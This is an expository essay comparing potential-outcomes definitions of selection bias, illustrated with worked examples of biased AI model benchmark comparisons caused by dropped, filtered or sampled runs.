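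Under the case-control condition, the part of X that affects the outcome may affect selection only through the outcome. Schnell and Kenah use this idea to simplify the original condition, which they criticise for needing two SWIGs and an extra assumption whose purpose is hard to see. Their version uses a single SWIG, which represents an intervention, b, on only that part of X. The cohort condition becomes (X, S^b) ⊥ D^b | C. The case-control condition becomes (D^b, S^b) ⊥ X | C, and b must affect selection only through D.

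Sjölander's *Selection Bias with Outcome-dependent Sampling* (2023) makes a related distinction between selection that shares causes with the outcome and selection that the outcome influences. According to Schnell and Kenah, Sjölander shows that researchers can identify effects among the selected people in the first case but not the second.

### Why a collider at retention breaks both conditions

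Kenah proves that selection bias under the structural definition implies selection bias under the potential-outcomes definition. Suppose S is a collider on a path between X and D, and the measured covariates can't block the path on either side of S. Then one unblocked part of the path links X to S, and another links D to S.

Setting X = x removes the arrows that leave X, but the part of the path between D and S remains, so D^x and S^x are still connected and the cohort condition fails. Setting D = d removes the arrows that leave D, but the part of the path between X and S remains, so X and S^d are still connected and the case-control condition fails. The same argument works if S is a descendant of the collider.

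Suppose one developer contests its model's failures and the evaluator drops the contested runs. Whether a run is kept then depends on both the model and the result. The cohort condition fails because the evaluator keeps that model's successes more often than its failures. The case-control condition fails because the evaluator drops that model's failures more often than the other model's. Adjusting for task difficulty would not make either condition hold.

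Kenah also went through the examples in the paper by Hernán and colleagues that introduced the structural definition. In every example, the two approaches led to the same conclusions about whether selection bias was present and how to control it.

### Selection bias with no collider at retention

The converse of the theorem is false. In the graph X → D ← C → S, which Hernán drew for Greenland's cohort, S is not a collider. But if the analyst does not condition on C, S^x and D^x are connected through C, so the cohort condition fails. The case-control condition also fails, because it compares runs with the same result, which means conditioning on D. D is a collider between X and C, so this connects X to C and therefore to S.

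Kenah gives a case-control example in which D also affects S directly. In an evaluation, this could happen if reviewers read all the failures on hard tasks, a third of those on easy tasks, and a tenth of the successes, regardless of which model produced them. In the invented pool, the stronger model fails on 30 easy and 120 hard tasks, and the weaker one on 120 easy and 140 hard tasks. The reviewers therefore read 130 of the stronger model's 150 failures (87%) but only 180 of the weaker model's 260 (69%). Retention depends on the model because a larger share of the stronger model's failures are on hard tasks. If the analyst compares tasks of equal difficulty, the case-control condition holds again.

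X can also be a collider in usage logs, though not when both models run every task, since nothing then affects which model runs. Suppose a company sends its hard tasks and its confidential tasks to the stronger model, and later deletes most of the confidential logs. A non-confidential task that went to the stronger model was probably hard, so the surviving logs make that model look worse. The company also deletes the two models' logs at different rates, which rules out the case-control condition.

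Adjusting for confidentiality would make the association in the surviving logs match the association in all the logs. It would still not give the causal effect, because the stronger model received harder tasks. Adjusting for difficulty would solve both problems. Kenah's example has the same pattern, where controlling for one variable removes only the descriptive bias and controlling for another also removes the confounding.

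In Kenah's other example, a randomised trial, researchers choose participants partly by traits (C) that affect the disease (D), and then assign treatment (X). People outside the trial may have almost no chance of getting the treatment, so selection (S) affects treatment, and the graph contains the path X ← S ← C → D. S is the middle of a chain, not a collider. Randomisation makes the treatment groups alike within the trial, so the estimate is right for the participants. For the eligible population, however, the cohort condition holds only given C, and the researchers may have to adjust for C if the effect varies with it.

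Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool have the same structure. So does a benchmark whose curators choose tasks before anyone runs a model on them. Running both models on every chosen task makes the comparison fair for those tasks. To extend the comparison to all the tasks the curators considered, the evaluator needs to measure the traits that influenced both the curators' choices and the models' success.

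### When the gap does not change

Under this definition, a sample can also have selection bias when the estimate of interest is correct. Suppose the stronger model leads by 20 points on both easy and hard tasks. Losing half the hard tasks would raise both models' scores but leave the gap at 20. Without adjustment for difficulty, both of Kenah's conditions would still fail.

Berkson's hospital is a more extreme case under the second set of admission rates. Those rates left the two diseases unrelated among the patients but changed how common each disease is. Both conditions fail because admission depends on each disease given the other.

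Kenah accepts that selection bias in this sense need not alter a particular measure, but recommends recording the covariates so that researchers can check. A definition that does not depend on the choice of measure almost has to allow for this, since a sample can give the right gap between success rates but the wrong ratio.

An evaluator who only wants the gap between two models' scores needs only a weaker assumption. Dahabreh and colleagues show that researchers can identify an average effect in a target population if, among people with the same traits, the average effect is the same for participants and non-participants, even if their outcomes differ. For example, both models could score ten points lower on the dropped tasks than on retained tasks with the same measured traits. Kenah's cohort condition would fail and both scores would be too high, but the gap would be correct once the evaluator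 adjusted for the measured traits. Dahabreh and colleagues still prefer the stronger assumption for most of their analysis because average outcomes also matter in themselves, as a model's absolute score often does.

Other definitions are broader than Kenah's. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) defines selection bias as preferential inclusion that gives the observed variables a different distribution in the selected data than in the full population. By that definition, the sample that lost half its hard tasks is still biased after the evaluator measures difficulty and corrects the gap. Kenah's definition is more useful for deciding whether adjustment can work.

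But Qiu and colleagues also show that the average effect can sometimes be recovered even when selection depends on the outcome. They assume that the outcomes follow a certain family of smooth distributions and extrapolate from the observed part. Their main results assume continuous outcomes, so they do not apply directly to tasks that a model either passes or fails.

### Generalising and transporting a result

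Kenah's conditions concern the eligible pool that the evaluator has named. Dahabreh and colleagues use the term "generalizability" when the target population lies within the group eligible for a trial, and "transportability" when it includes people who could not have taken part. Kenah says that the absence of selection bias guarantees generalizability but not transportability, because the causal graph may differ in another population.

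OpenAI scored 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Using those 477 to estimate the gap on all 500 is generalising. Estimating the gap for Java programs is transporting, because every task in the benchmark comes from a Python project. A sample could satisfy the cohort condition perfectly for the 500 tasks and still give a poor estimate for Java programs.

Transporting a result is sometimes reasonable. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a trial that recruited only in certain places, whose researchers believe that location makes no difference to the outcome once they account for other traits. An evaluator would similarly have to believe that Python and Java tasks of the same difficulty, length and so on would produce the same gap between the two models. To test that belief, the evaluator would have to run both models on some Java tasks, because Python results can't test it even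 if the evaluator recovers all 23 missing tasks.

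## Which effect is being estimated: splitting the bias into parts

Kenah defines selection bias relative to the eligible pool. An evaluator may instead want the capability gap on only the tasks that were selected, and a sample can give an accurate estimate of one gap but not the other. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (2018) allows for both by defining selection bias as the difference between an estimate and the causal effect in either the whole population or a subset of it. Other epidemiologists have tried to split the total error into parts, but they disagree about where to divide it.

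### Type 1 and type 2

Lu, Cole, Howe and Westreich proposed one split in *Toward a clearer definition of selection bias when estimating causal effects* (2022). They count as selection bias any departure from the true effect in the population before selection, provided that selection caused it. For two models, the estimate is the observed gap between their success rates in the retained sample:

P(D = 1 | X = 1, S = 1) − P(D = 1 | X = 0, S = 1).

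Type 1 selection bias is the observed gap minus the true gap in the retained sample. Type 2 is the true gap in the retained sample minus the true gap in the pool. The two add up to the total error.

Lu, Cole and colleagues also attribute type 1 to restricting the data to one level of a collider or its descendant, and type 2 to restricting the data to one level of an effect modifier. The example of older and younger people was pure type 2, because the ratio of 2.33 was correct for the people who remained. The HIV example was pure type 1, because the treatment did nothing for anyone, so its true effect was zero both among the patients who stayed and among all who started.

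The terms have caught on to some extent. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* uses "Type I selection bias" as another name for bias from conditioning on a collider.

Type 2 is harder to see in a causal graph. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* notes that ordinary graphs can't formally represent an effect that varies, and uses a dotted arrow from the modifier to the effect instead. For example, a graph showing that difficulty affects both success and retention doesn't show whether the gap between two models is wider on hard tasks.

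### Which runs make up the retained sample

Both types refer to the true effect in the retained sample, but that phrase is ambiguous if the choice of model affects which runs survive. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) illustrates the ambiguity with an imaginary company that gives its staff more control over their hours and tasks, hoping to reduce sick days. The company studies its current employees. The programme may persuade some people with chronic illnesses to stay who would otherwise have left, so giving it to everyone would change who the current employees are. "The effect among current employees" could therefore mean either the effect on the people who work there now, or the difference in sick days between the workforce the company would have with the programme and the one it would have without it.

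Mathur and Shpitser therefore define three quantities, each among cases with the same measured traits, C. The formulas below omit C for brevity.

- Gap in the pool: P(D^1 = 1) − P(D^0 = 1)
- Gap in the sample actually retained: P(D^1 = 1 | S = 1) − P(D^0 = 1 | S = 1)
- Net treatment difference: P(D^1 = 1 | S^1 = 1) − P(D^0 = 1 | S^0 = 1)

The gap in the retained sample is the difference between how the two models would do on the tasks from the runs the evaluator kept. The net treatment difference instead compares the runs that would be kept if every task went to one model with the runs that would be kept if every task went to the other. These two sets of runs may cover different tasks, so the net treatment difference is generally not a causal effect.

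The invented pool of 300 easy and 200 hard tasks shows how much the three can differ. Suppose both models run every task, but the stronger model's provider drops the connection on a random half of the hard tasks. The evaluator keeps 900 of the 1,000 runs, and a third of those are on hard tasks.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 70% | 48% | 22 points |
| Sample actually retained | 73.3% | 50% | 23.3 points |
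| Net treatment difference | 77.5% | 48% | 29.5 points |

An evaluator who compares the scores of the surviving runs estimates an effect of 29.5 points. This estimate is off by 7.5 points, of which 6.2 are type 1 bias and 1.3 are type 2 bias.

"The retained sample" could also mean the 400 tasks on which both runs were retained, where the gap is 25 points. An evaluator who runs both models on every task can list these tasks, but medical researchers can't list the equivalent patients.

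Mathur and Shpitser say that the net treatment difference is of interest in some studies but not others. A firm that uses only the answers it receives might want this difference, because it shows how much more often the stronger model's delivered answers are right. But it doesn't account for the stronger model delivering fewer answers.

### Internal and net-external bias

Mathur and Shpitser split the total error at the net treatment difference. Internal bias is the observed gap minus the net treatment difference, and net-external bias is the net treatment difference minus the gap in the pool. Analysts can check for each on the SWIG for setting X to x:

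- If D^x ⊥ X | (S^x, C), there is no internal bias.
- If D^x ⊥ S^x | C, there is no net-external bias.

Avoiding internal bias requires that the tasks model x ran are no easier or harder for it than the tasks the other model ran, among tasks with the same traits whose runs would survive under model x. Avoiding net-external bias requires that model x would do equally well on the runs it would keep and the runs it would lose, among tasks with the same traits.

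If both conditions hold, the observed gap equals all three quantities. If only the condition for internal bias holds, the observed gap equals the net treatment difference, and it also equals the gap in the retained sample if X does not affect S. Mathur and Shpitser prove that if C is enough to control confounding, the condition for net-external bias implies the condition for internal bias, so the analyst only has to check the first.

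When both models run every task, nothing affects X, so X is not connected to anything in the SWIG and the condition that rules out internal bias always holds. The observed gap is then the net treatment difference under any retention rule, and any selection bias is entirely net-external.

Internal bias is a danger when people choose their own treatment. Mathur and Shpitser consider studies of whether Covid-19 vaccination (X) prevents infection (D) that have data only on people who chose to take a test (S). Cautious people (V) may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to get tested. People who have been near someone with symptoms (W) may be more likely both to get tested and to be infected. Apart from any effect of the vaccine, the graph is

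X ← V → S ← W → D.

Without adjustment, both conditions fail. Adjusting for caution closes the path between X and D, which is enough to estimate the effect among people who took a test. But retention and infection remain connected through W, so estimating the effect for everyone also requires measuring and adjusting for contact with symptomatic people.

A study from India combined 583 visitors to a testing clinic with 55 hospital patients. Full vaccination was associated with 83% lower odds of infection, and adjusting for age and other illnesses hardly changed the estimate. Mathur and Shpitser find this somewhat reassuring, but only if the adjustment covers every common cause of testing and infection. Contact with a sick person could be a common cause that the study missed.

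### One error, two classifications

The two splits can put the same error in different categories. Suppose the investigators in the HIV example assigned the useless treatment at random. Among the patients who stayed, the risk of AIDS is 4.5 points lower with the treatment than without it. Under the split by Lu, Cole and colleagues, all 4.5 points are type 1.

Under Mathur and Shpitser's split, there is no internal bias, because nothing affects a random assignment. All 4.5 points of bias are net-external. They arise because the patients who would stay if everyone were treated are healthier, on average, than those who would stay if no one were treated. The word "external" could mislead readers into thinking that the estimate is right for the study's own participants.

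Mathur and Shpitser's paper is inconsistent on this point. It describes internal bias as arising when selection opens a noncausal path, and gives X → S ← V → D as an example. But when it later applies the formal condition to the company's programme, which has this graph, the condition holds. In the SWIG, the arrow into S^x comes from the fixed half of X, so the path doesn't reach the random half. The formal condition is the one they prove, so its result of no internal bias should stand.

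The main advantage of their split is that each part has its own graphical test, even when the treatment affects selection. Lu, Cole and colleagues had offered only an informal rule for type 1, which is that restricting to a level of a collider, or of its descendant, opens a noncausal backdoor path between exposure and outcome. A backdoor path begins with an arrow into the exposure. Mathur and Shpitser object that this rule, read literally, fails on two simple graphs.

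In X → D → S, retention depends only on the result, as when reviewers read all the failures and a tenth of the successes. S is neither a collider nor the descendant of one, and there is no backdoor path, yet the comparison is not guaranteed to give the true gap in the sample. Lu, Cole and colleagues reached the right verdict on this graph, but according to Mathur and Shpitser, the rule supports it only after ad hoc changes to the graph. (Drawing in another cause of D would be one such change, since D would then be a collider and S its descendant.)

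If X and D both affect S, then S is a collider, but the open path X → S ← D is not a backdoor path, because it begins with an arrow out of X. Replacing "backdoor path" with "noncausal path" would fix the rule for this graph.

These objections concern a rule for reading graphs and don't affect the definitions of type 1 and type 2. The ambiguity about the retained sample is more serious, because the size of each type depends on how the analyst resolves it. In *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature*, a commentary on the paper, Lu, Howe and colleagues (2025) call the paper particularly insightful for addressing treatments that affect selection, a topic they say earlier work had underexplored.

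### Selection that does no harm

*Non-random selection with and without bias due to selecting on an exposure* argues that epidemiologists, by concentrating on when non-random selection causes bias, have paid too little attention to when it does not. Whether such selection causes bias depends on the causal structure and on the estimand, the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

Suppose an evaluator grades all of the stronger model's runs but, to save money, only a random tenth of the weaker model's. Retention depends heavily on X and on nothing else. In the SWIG, the only arrow into S^x comes from the fixed half of X, so S^x is independent of D^x and both of Mathur and Shpitser's conditions hold. Apart from chance, the scores are still 70% and 48%. But if the evaluator wanted the success rate across all runs of both models, the same sample would give 68% instead of 59%, because most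 of its runs come from the stronger model.

*Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity* (Rohde and Hazlett, 2023) likewise finds that selection influenced by the treatment does not always bias the estimate for the sample.

### When retention changes the result

Rohde and Hazlett use police records to show another ambiguity in an effect "among the selected". Officers file a record only when they stop someone, and they can't use force without making a stop. Among people stopped, the effect of perceived race on the use of force could mean its effect once the stop has begun. It could also include the chance that officers would not have stopped the same person if they had perceived a different race.

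Something similar happens if an evaluator leaves out the tasks that a model refuses. A model can't solve a task it refuses, so here S affects D. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the gap in the pool combines differences in ability with differences in refusal rates. Leaving refusals out gives the net treatment difference, which compares the models on the tasks each one attempted.

Mathur and Shpitser define another quantity that suits this case, the effect of the treatment if everyone were also made to stay in the sample. For the two models, it is the gap that would appear if both attempted every task. The condition for estimating it resembles the one for net-external bias, but uses the potential outcome under interventions on both the model and retention. A reviewer who discards a transcript after the run has ended does not change the result, so this quantity equals the gap in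 the pool. For refusals, the two gaps can differ, and the evaluator has to decide which one the conclusion is about.

### Recovering the gap when the conditions fail

Mathur and Shpitser's conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. They apply only to comparisons within the retained sample that adjust for traits the treatment doesn't affect. Zhang and Lu (2025) show in *Generalized Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias* that when the conditions fail, researchers can sometimes use other data to recover the effect in the population.

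They simulate a trial of a malaria drug that doesn't work. Each participant has a 40% risk of malaria with or without it. The drug and malaria both make fever more likely, and participants with a fever have a 90% chance of taking a blood test, compared with 10% for the rest. Their figures imply that about 57% of treated people who take the test have malaria, compared with 68% of untreated people, so the drug seems to prevent malaria.

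Fever fully explains the link between malaria and testing. If the researchers know who had a fever, including among people who skipped the test, they can weight each tested person without a fever by ten and each tested person with a fever by 1/0.9. The estimated effect is then zero, apart from chance. They can also work out the malaria rate at each level of fever and average it over everyone in the same treatment group:

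P(D^x = 1) = Σ_l P(D = 1 | X = x, L = l, S = 1) × P(L = l | X = x),

where L is fever.

L could also be the length of a run. Suppose an evaluator has logged the length of every run but lost many of the results, more often for long runs. If length explains the whole link between success and retention for each model, the evaluator can use the remaining results to estimate each model's success rate at each length, then average those rates over the lengths of all that model's runs. Unlike a comparison of runs of equal length, this includes any advantage a model gains by working longer, because each model keeps its own mix of lengths. The method won't work with a strict time limit, which leaves no results for runs above the limit.

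### Definitions that disagree

Kenah; Lu, Cole and colleagues; and Mathur and Shpitser all define their terms with potential outcomes, yet they can disagree about whether a sample is biased. If exchangeability holds given C, Mathur and Shpitser's condition for net-external bias holds on a graph exactly when Kenah's cohort condition does. But Kenah also accepts samples that satisfy only the case-control condition.

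When reviewers read every failure and a tenth of the successes, there is no selection bias under Kenah's definition, but Mathur and Shpitser's condition for ruling out net-external bias fails. They acknowledge that this kind of selection can leave an odds ratio unbiased even though their conditions fail. Under the definition by Lu, Cole and colleagues, whether there is bias depends on the measure. The gap is biased, since it shrinks from 22 points to about 10, but the odds ratio is not.

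The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. When the gap is the same on easy and hard tasks, losing half the hard tasks causes no selection bias in the gap under Lu, Cole and colleagues' definition. Without adjustment for difficulty, there is still selection bias under Kenah's definition, and Mathur and Shpitser's condition for net-external bias still fails.

Kenah's definition tests whether an evaluator can recover at least an odds ratio for the pool from the retained sample and the measured traits. Lu, Cole and colleagues' definition measures how far a particular estimate is from the pool's true value, and how much of that error would remain if the evaluator made claims only about the retained sample. Mathur and Shpitser's conditions show which of several gaps the comparison is sure to estimate. Kenah's definition alone is not enough for an evaluator who reports only a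 capability gap, because a sample can satisfy it by preserving the odds ratio while the gap is wrong by more than half.

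## Worked calculations: four retention rules and the verdicts on them

The definitions are easier to compare on invented pools, where we know how good the models are. In each pool below, two models run every task, and the evaluator then loses or discards some runs. All figures are expected values, so none of the errors comes from chance. Because both models run every task, there is no confounding, and any error in the measured gap between the models is net-external in Mathur and Shpitser's terms.

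### Keeping mostly hard tasks

The first pool has 500 easy and 500 hard tasks. Model A solves 95% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 20%. To make the test harder, the evaluator keeps a random 20% of the easy tasks and a random 80% of the hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 500 | 500 | 72.5% | 55% | 17.5 points |
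| Kept | 100 | 400 | 59% | 34% | 25 points |
| Dropped | 400 | 100 | 86% | 76% | 10 points |

The gap in the pool is the average of the gaps among the kept and dropped tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. Rohde and Hazlett write out this identity for populations. If the evaluator had kept the other half of the tasks, A's lead would have been 10 points instead of 25.

The graph is X → D ← C → S, where C is difficulty. Only one arrow enters S, so S is not a collider, and there is no selection bias under the structural definition. In the SWIG for setting X to x, the arrows are x → D^x, C → D^x and C → S, and no arrows enter or leave X. S has no superscript because the choice of model doesn't change which tasks the evaluator keeps.

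Greenland's cohort has the same graph, so here too both of Kenah's conditions fail until the evaluator conditions on C.

The error in the gap has a simple formula:

error = (share of hard tasks in the sample − share in the pool) × (gap on hard tasks − gap on easy tasks)
= (0.8 − 0.5) × (30 − 5) = 7.5 points.

The error is zero if either bracket is zero. Hernán states the second requirement differently, saying that the link between the trait and the outcome must differ between levels of the exposure. From easy to hard tasks, A drops 45 points and B drops 70, and the difference of 25 equals the second bracket. An evaluator can therefore check either whether the gap between the models is wider on hard tasks or whether one model drops more from easy to hard tasks.

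The 25-point gap is correct for the 500 tasks in the sample, so the whole error is type 2 selection bias in the classification by Lu, Cole and colleagues. Retention predicts the size of the gap without influencing it. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* calls this effect modification by proxy.

Now suppose B solves 75% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so that A leads by 20 points on both kinds.

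| | Pool | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 72.5% | 59% |
| B's score | 52.5% | 39% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of scores | 1.38 | 1.51 |
| Odds ratio | 2.39 | 2.25 |

Both scores fall by 13.5 points, so the gap between them stays the same. But the odds ratio falls, and the ratio of the scores rises, so an evaluator who wrote that A solves 38% more tasks than B would have to write 51% after the selection.

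In a 2021 draft, Kenah explains this by comparing four versions of the reported measure: unadjusted in the pool, adjusted for C in the pool, adjusted in the sample, and unadjusted in the sample. Adjustment is unnecessary when all four are equal. If there is no unmeasured selection bias given C, only the two adjusted versions are guaranteed to match. Kenah concludes that when selection requires conditioning on C and the exposure has an effect, at most one of the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio needs no adjustment. In this example, only the difference needs none.

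The verdicts of Kenah and of Mathur and Shpitser depend only on the graph, which hasn't changed, so they stay the same. Under the definition of Lu, Cole and colleagues, the gap has no bias but the ratio has type 2 bias.

### Keeping the tasks that one model failed

A causal graph looks the same whether a trait changes the size of an effect or reverses its direction, as Hernán and colleagues note, but a reversal can do much more damage.

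Suppose a pool has 500 algebra and 500 geometry problems. Model F solves 90% of the algebra and 30% of the geometry. Model N solves 30% of the algebra and 90% of the geometry, so both score 60% overall. The evaluator runs F once on every problem and keeps only the problems F fails, as developers sometimes do to make benchmarks harder. F fails 50 algebra and 350 geometry problems.

The evaluator then runs both models on those 400 problems. F solves 45 algebra problems and 105 geometry problems, a score of 37.5%. N solves 15 algebra problems and 315 geometry problems, a score of 82.5%. The models tie on the full pool, but N leads by 45 points on the retained problems, and F would lead by 30 points on the 600 dropped problems.

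Let W be the result of F's filter run. The graph is then

X → D ← C → W → S.

X does not affect S, even though the rule uses one model's results. X is the model whose run the evaluator scores, and a problem that F failed in the filter run stays in the sample whichever model is scored. S has only one arrow into it, so there is no selection bias under the structural definition.

The SWIG has the arrows x → D^x, C → D^x, C → W and W → S, with X again unconnected. The path between D^x and S runs through C, the kind of problem, so conditioning on C closes it. As with the difficulty rule, the whole error is type 2 in Lu, Cole and colleagues' terms and net-external in Mathur and Shpitser's. The same formula gives its size. Geometry's share rises from 50% to 87.5%, and N's lead is 60 points on geometry and −60 on algebra, so the error is 0.375 × 120 = 45 points.

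### No effect on any task, or no effect on average

One argument for the structural definition is that selection without a collider can't create an association when the exposure has no effect. This is true only if "no effect" means no effect on any task, or at least none within any kind of task. Selection seems to create such an association here because F and N are equal only on average.

If the models' results on a given problem are independent, F alone solves 330 of the 1,000 problems, N alone solves another 330, both solve 270, and neither solves 70. The choice of model therefore changes the result on 660 problems. Those changes cancel in the pool, but not in a sample that is seven-eighths geometry.

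In an appendix, Hernán and colleagues define an effect on one person separately from an average effect on a population. They also write that a causal graph represents a causal risk ratio of one by having no path of arrows from exposure to outcome. In this pool, F and N both score 60%, but the arrow from X to D has to stay because leaving it out requires more than equal averages. The graph therefore has an arrow from X to D even though the two are not associated, which is a failure of faithfulness. If an evaluator misapplied the statement about risk ratios and erased the arrow because the scores are equal, X would be connected to nothing, and the graph would imply that the two models tie in every sample selected by kind of problem.

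The problem doesn't depend on an exact tie, which is unlikely in practice. If N solved 28% of the algebra and 88% of the geometry, it would trail F by two points in the pool but lead by 43 among the problems F failed, so the filter would reverse the ranking.

### Fresh runs and reused runs

The evaluator might save money by reusing the filter run to score F. F then scores 0%, because the sample contains only problems it failed, and N's lead grows from 45 points to 82.5.

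Reusing the run adds an arrow from W to D, because F's filter result is now also its scored result. S still has only one arrow into it, so the structural definition gives the same verdict as before, but Kenah's definition gives a different one. The path D^x ← W → S stays open when the evaluator conditions on the kind of problem, so the cohort condition fails. The case-control condition also fails, because among successful runs on algebra, the evaluator keeps none of F's and 10% of N's.

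With fresh runs, reweighting the sample to the pool's equal mix of algebra and geometry gives both models their correct 60%. With the reused run, it gives N 60% but leaves F at 0%, since F has no successes to reweight.

Conditioning on W as well makes the cohort condition hold, but positivity fails because the sample contains no problem that F passed in the filter run. Positivity failed in the same way when the test machine crashed on every hard task. The evaluator doesn't need to reconstruct F's score, though, because the filter run covered the whole pool and F scored 60% on it.

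The reused run is a harder case for the structural definition than the tie. If N is replaced with an exact copy of F, both models score 37.5% on fresh runs. If the evaluator reuses the filter run, F scores 0% and its copy scores 37.5%, although they have the same chance of solving every problem. X still affects D, because it determines which of two attempts counts, and two attempts by the same model can differ. So the retention rule creates a gap between identical models without a collider at S.

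The graph with W is more accurate than one without it, because changing which model the evaluator scores would not change which problems F had failed. A defender of the definition could make S a collider by leaving out W and adding arrows from both X and D to S, on the grounds that retention follows the scored result for F's runs but not for N's.

The classification by Lu, Cole and colleagues depends on what D^x stands for in this case. If it is the attempt that the evaluator scored, F's true score in the sample is 0%, and all 82.5 points are type 2. If it is a new attempt, F's true score in the sample is 37.5%, the true gap there is 45 points, and the other 37.5 points are type 1.

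Reweighting can fail even with fresh runs. The calculation assumed that F has the same chance of solving every problem of a given kind. Suppose instead that F always solves half of the algebra problems and has an 80% chance on each of the others, and that it has a 60% chance on each problem in half of the geometry set and never solves the rest. Its averages are still 90% and 30%, and the filter still keeps 50 algebra and 350 geometry problems. But within each kind, the filter now keeps a larger share of the problems that F is less likely to solve. On fresh runs, F solves 80% of the kept algebra problems and 17% of the kept geometry problems, so reweighting gives it 49% instead of 60%. If F got the same result every time it tried a problem, it would fail every kept problem again and score 0%.

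### Losing one model's hard runs

Suppose models A and B are equally good on every task, and each solves 90% of 500 easy tasks and 30% of 500 hard ones. B's provider cuts off long connections, which removes 60% of B's hard runs. All of A's runs remain, and A scores 60%. B has 500 easy and 200 hard runs left, 510 of them successful, and scores 72.9%. B's score is 12.9 points higher because its service is less reliable.

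The graph is X → S ← C → D. S is a collider, so conditioning on it is selection bias under the structural definition. The SWIG for setting X to x has the arrows x → S^x, C → S^x and C → D. This time D has no superscript, because the choice of model doesn't affect the result.

As in the earlier example of crashes and dropped connections, Kenah's case-control condition fails but the cohort condition holds given difficulty, so there is no unmeasured selection bias given difficulty.

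Lu, Cole and colleagues would class the whole error as type 1. Each model would score 65.3% on the tasks behind the 1,700 surviving runs, so the true gap is zero in both the sample and the pool. For Mathur and Shpitser, the error is entirely net-external, as it was in the example of the useless HIV treatment.

Here the error is the difference between the models' shares of hard runs, multiplied by the effect of difficulty on success: (50% − 28.6%) × 60 points = 12.9 points. This error can occur even if the gap is the same on easy and hard tasks. Kenah draws the same contrast in a 2021 draft. If the gap is the same at every level of C, selection leaves the unadjusted gap unchanged when only C affects retention, but not when X and C both do.

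Comparing the models only on tasks for which both runs survived removes the false gap here, but only because the two models are equally good on each kind of task. This comparison leaves 500 easy and 200 hard tasks, on which both models score 72.9%. Suppose instead that the models have the abilities from the first example, where A solves 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones and B solves 90% and 20%, and that A loses 60% of its hard runs.

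| Comparison | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 72.5% | 55% | 17.5 points |
| All surviving runs | 82.1% | 55% | 27.1 points |
| Tasks with both runs | 82.1% | 70% | 12.1 points |

Using all the surviving runs overstates the gap by 9.6 points, while using only complete pairs understates it by 5.4. The complete pairs avoid the collider problem but include too few hard tasks, the opposite of what happens under the difficulty rule. Adjusting for difficulty gives a gap of 17.5 points with either set of runs.

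The two types of selection bias can also have opposite signs, as they do in the 9.6-point error. The true gap in the sample of surviving runs is 15.3 points, so type 1 bias is +11.8 points and type 2 bias is −2.2 points.

As in the HIV example, an open collider path creates no false gap if the choice of model changes a run's chance of survival by the same factor at every level of difficulty. Suppose the test machine crashes on 10% of easy runs and 50% of hard runs for both of the two equal models, and B's provider also drops half of B's runs at random. A is left with 450 easy and 250 hard runs, and B with 225 and 125. Both have the same mix of easy and hard runs, so both score 68.6%, which is too high, but the gap between them is correctly zero.

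Hernán and colleagues illustrate this exception with a gene that raises the risk of heart attacks and an operation that prevents deaths from a tumour. If the two causes of death are independent, the gene and the operation remain unassociated among the survivors, though they are associated among the dead. The same is true of the runs. If the lost runs had finished, A would have scored 40% on its lost runs and B 55.4% on its own.

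A graph shows the exception if it splits S into two variables, surviving the machine and surviving the provider. A kept run has survived both, so the evaluator has conditioned on both variables. Neither is a collider, so conditioning on them blocks the path. The exception fails if the provider drops long runs more often, because hard tasks tend to take longer.

### Sampling runs by result

For the last rule, suppose a stronger model solves 80% of 1,000 tasks and a weaker one solves 50%. Reviewers keep every failed run and a random tenth of the successful ones.

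| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, pool | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Weaker model, pool | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Stronger model, kept | 80 | 200 | 28.6% |
| Weaker model, kept | 50 | 500 | 9.1% |

The gap between the success rates falls from 30 percentage points to 19.5, while their ratio rises from 1.6 to 3.1. The odds ratio stays at 4.

The graph is X → D → S. No noncausal path opens between X and D, so there is no selection bias under the structural definition. The SWIG for setting X to x is x → D^x → S^x, with X unconnected. Conditioning on task traits can't remove the arrow from the potential outcome D^x to retention S^x, so the cohort condition fails. In the SWIG for setting D to d, the arrows are X → D and d → S^d. No path joins X to S^d, so the case-control condition holds without adjustment.

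So there is no selection bias under Kenah's definition, even though the gap is wrong by 10.5 points. An evaluator who relies on this definition should say which of the two conditions holds.

The gap can also grow. If the models solved 99% and 90% of the tasks, the same sampling would give them 90.8% and 47.4%, turning a 9-point gap into one of 43.4 points. The ranking is safe, however. Each model's score in the sample depends only on its score p in the pool, through the formula

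0.1p / (0.1p + 1 − p),

which rises with p. Equal models stay equal and better models stay ahead, neither of which was true of the problems that F failed.

To apply the split by Lu, Cole and colleagues, we need the true gap on the tasks behind the 830 kept runs. A task that only the stronger model solves can enter through that model's success, with a probability of 0.1, and always enters through the weaker model's failure. It therefore contributes 1.1 runs on average. So does a task that only the weaker model solves. The tasks that only the stronger model solves outnumber the others by 300, however much the models' successes overlap, and tasks on which the models agree add nothing to the gap. The true gap in the sample is therefore

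(1.1 × 300) / 830 = 39.8 points.

The stronger model's advantage averages 39.8 points on the sampled tasks and 30 points in the whole pool, yet the observed gap is only 19.5 points. Type 1 bias, the observed gap minus the effect in the sample, is −20.3 points. Type 2 bias, the effect in the sample minus the effect in the pool, is +9.8 points. Mathur and Shpitser conclude from the same graph that the observed comparison gives the net treatment difference but neither the effect in the pool nor the effect in the sample.

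The odds ratio is correct for the pool but not for the sample, where the true value is 5.65 if the two models' results are independent and 7.85 if the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does. Kenah notes that Lu, Cole and colleagues designed their split for risk differences and risk ratios. If we extend it to the odds ratio, the two types of selection bias cancel exactly.

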